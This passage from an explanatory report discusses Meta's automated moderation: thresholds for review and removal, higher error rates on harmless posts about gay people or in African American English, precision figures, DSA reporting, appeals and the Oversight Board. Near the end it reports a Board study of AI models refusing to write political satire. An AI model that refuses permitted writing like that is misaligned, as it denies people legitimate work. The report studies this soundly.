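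The size of F also depends on the action. Holding a suspected call for violence for ten minutes until someone reads it does much less harm than deleting it and penalising the account. A platform can therefore use a low threshold for urgent review and a very high one for automatic removal. This only works if enough reviewers are available, so Meta's reduction in human review is a reason for a higher threshold. No threshold removes the inequality between groups, because if "gay" adds 0.24 to a score, harmless posts containing the word are closer to the threshold wherever the platform sets it.

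### Reports and appeals

Platforms publish some figures on their mistakes, but these rarely show how mistakes differ between groups. In late 2025, Meta began publishing the precision of its enforcement, which it estimates from samples (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so up to one in ten removals on Facebook and up to about one in eight on Instagram were wrong.

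Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also repeats a more flattering figure, that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts people produced in the third quarter of 2025. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion posts. The rate stayed about the same in the following quarter, except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

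Meta could also wrongly remove fewer than 0.1% of all posts and still have a high error rate on posts about one group. If harmless posts about gay people made up 1% of all posts and Meta wrongly removed 5% of them, those removals would add only 0.05 percentage points to the total. The figure covers every kind of violation, from scams to nudity, so it doesn't show how often Meta is wrong about hate speech.

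The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish transparency reports twice a year, and Meta has moved its own reports to the same schedule, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The Act also requires these platforms to report indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy for each official EU language. Those figures could help test, at least within Europe, the employees' claim that the new systems do worse in languages other than English. The Act does not require error rates for posts about particular groups or in particular dialects, so a report can comply fully while omitting errors on posts that contain the word "gay" or are written in African American English.

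Appeals provide another check, but only when users notice that their post was removed and think an appeal is worthwhile. Meta's new AI support assistant can explain why the company took a post down and what appeal options the user has, which may help people who don't know how to appeal. The assistant does not by itself give users human review of difficult cases, which employees say has become harder to get.

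As a last resort, some users can turn to the Oversight Board, whose 20 members make binding decisions on individual posts and issue policy recommendations that Meta must answer. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to carrying out or exploring 80% of them. The Board can correct a bad rule or a wrong decision, but it decides too few cases to measure how often a classifier fails.

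The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tests what models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI refuse to write, not which posts they would remove. A model that refuses to write political satire could still classify other people's satire correctly. To measure errors by group, the Board or another outside body would need to run matched posts through the moderation systems themselves, using Meta's policy and threshold.
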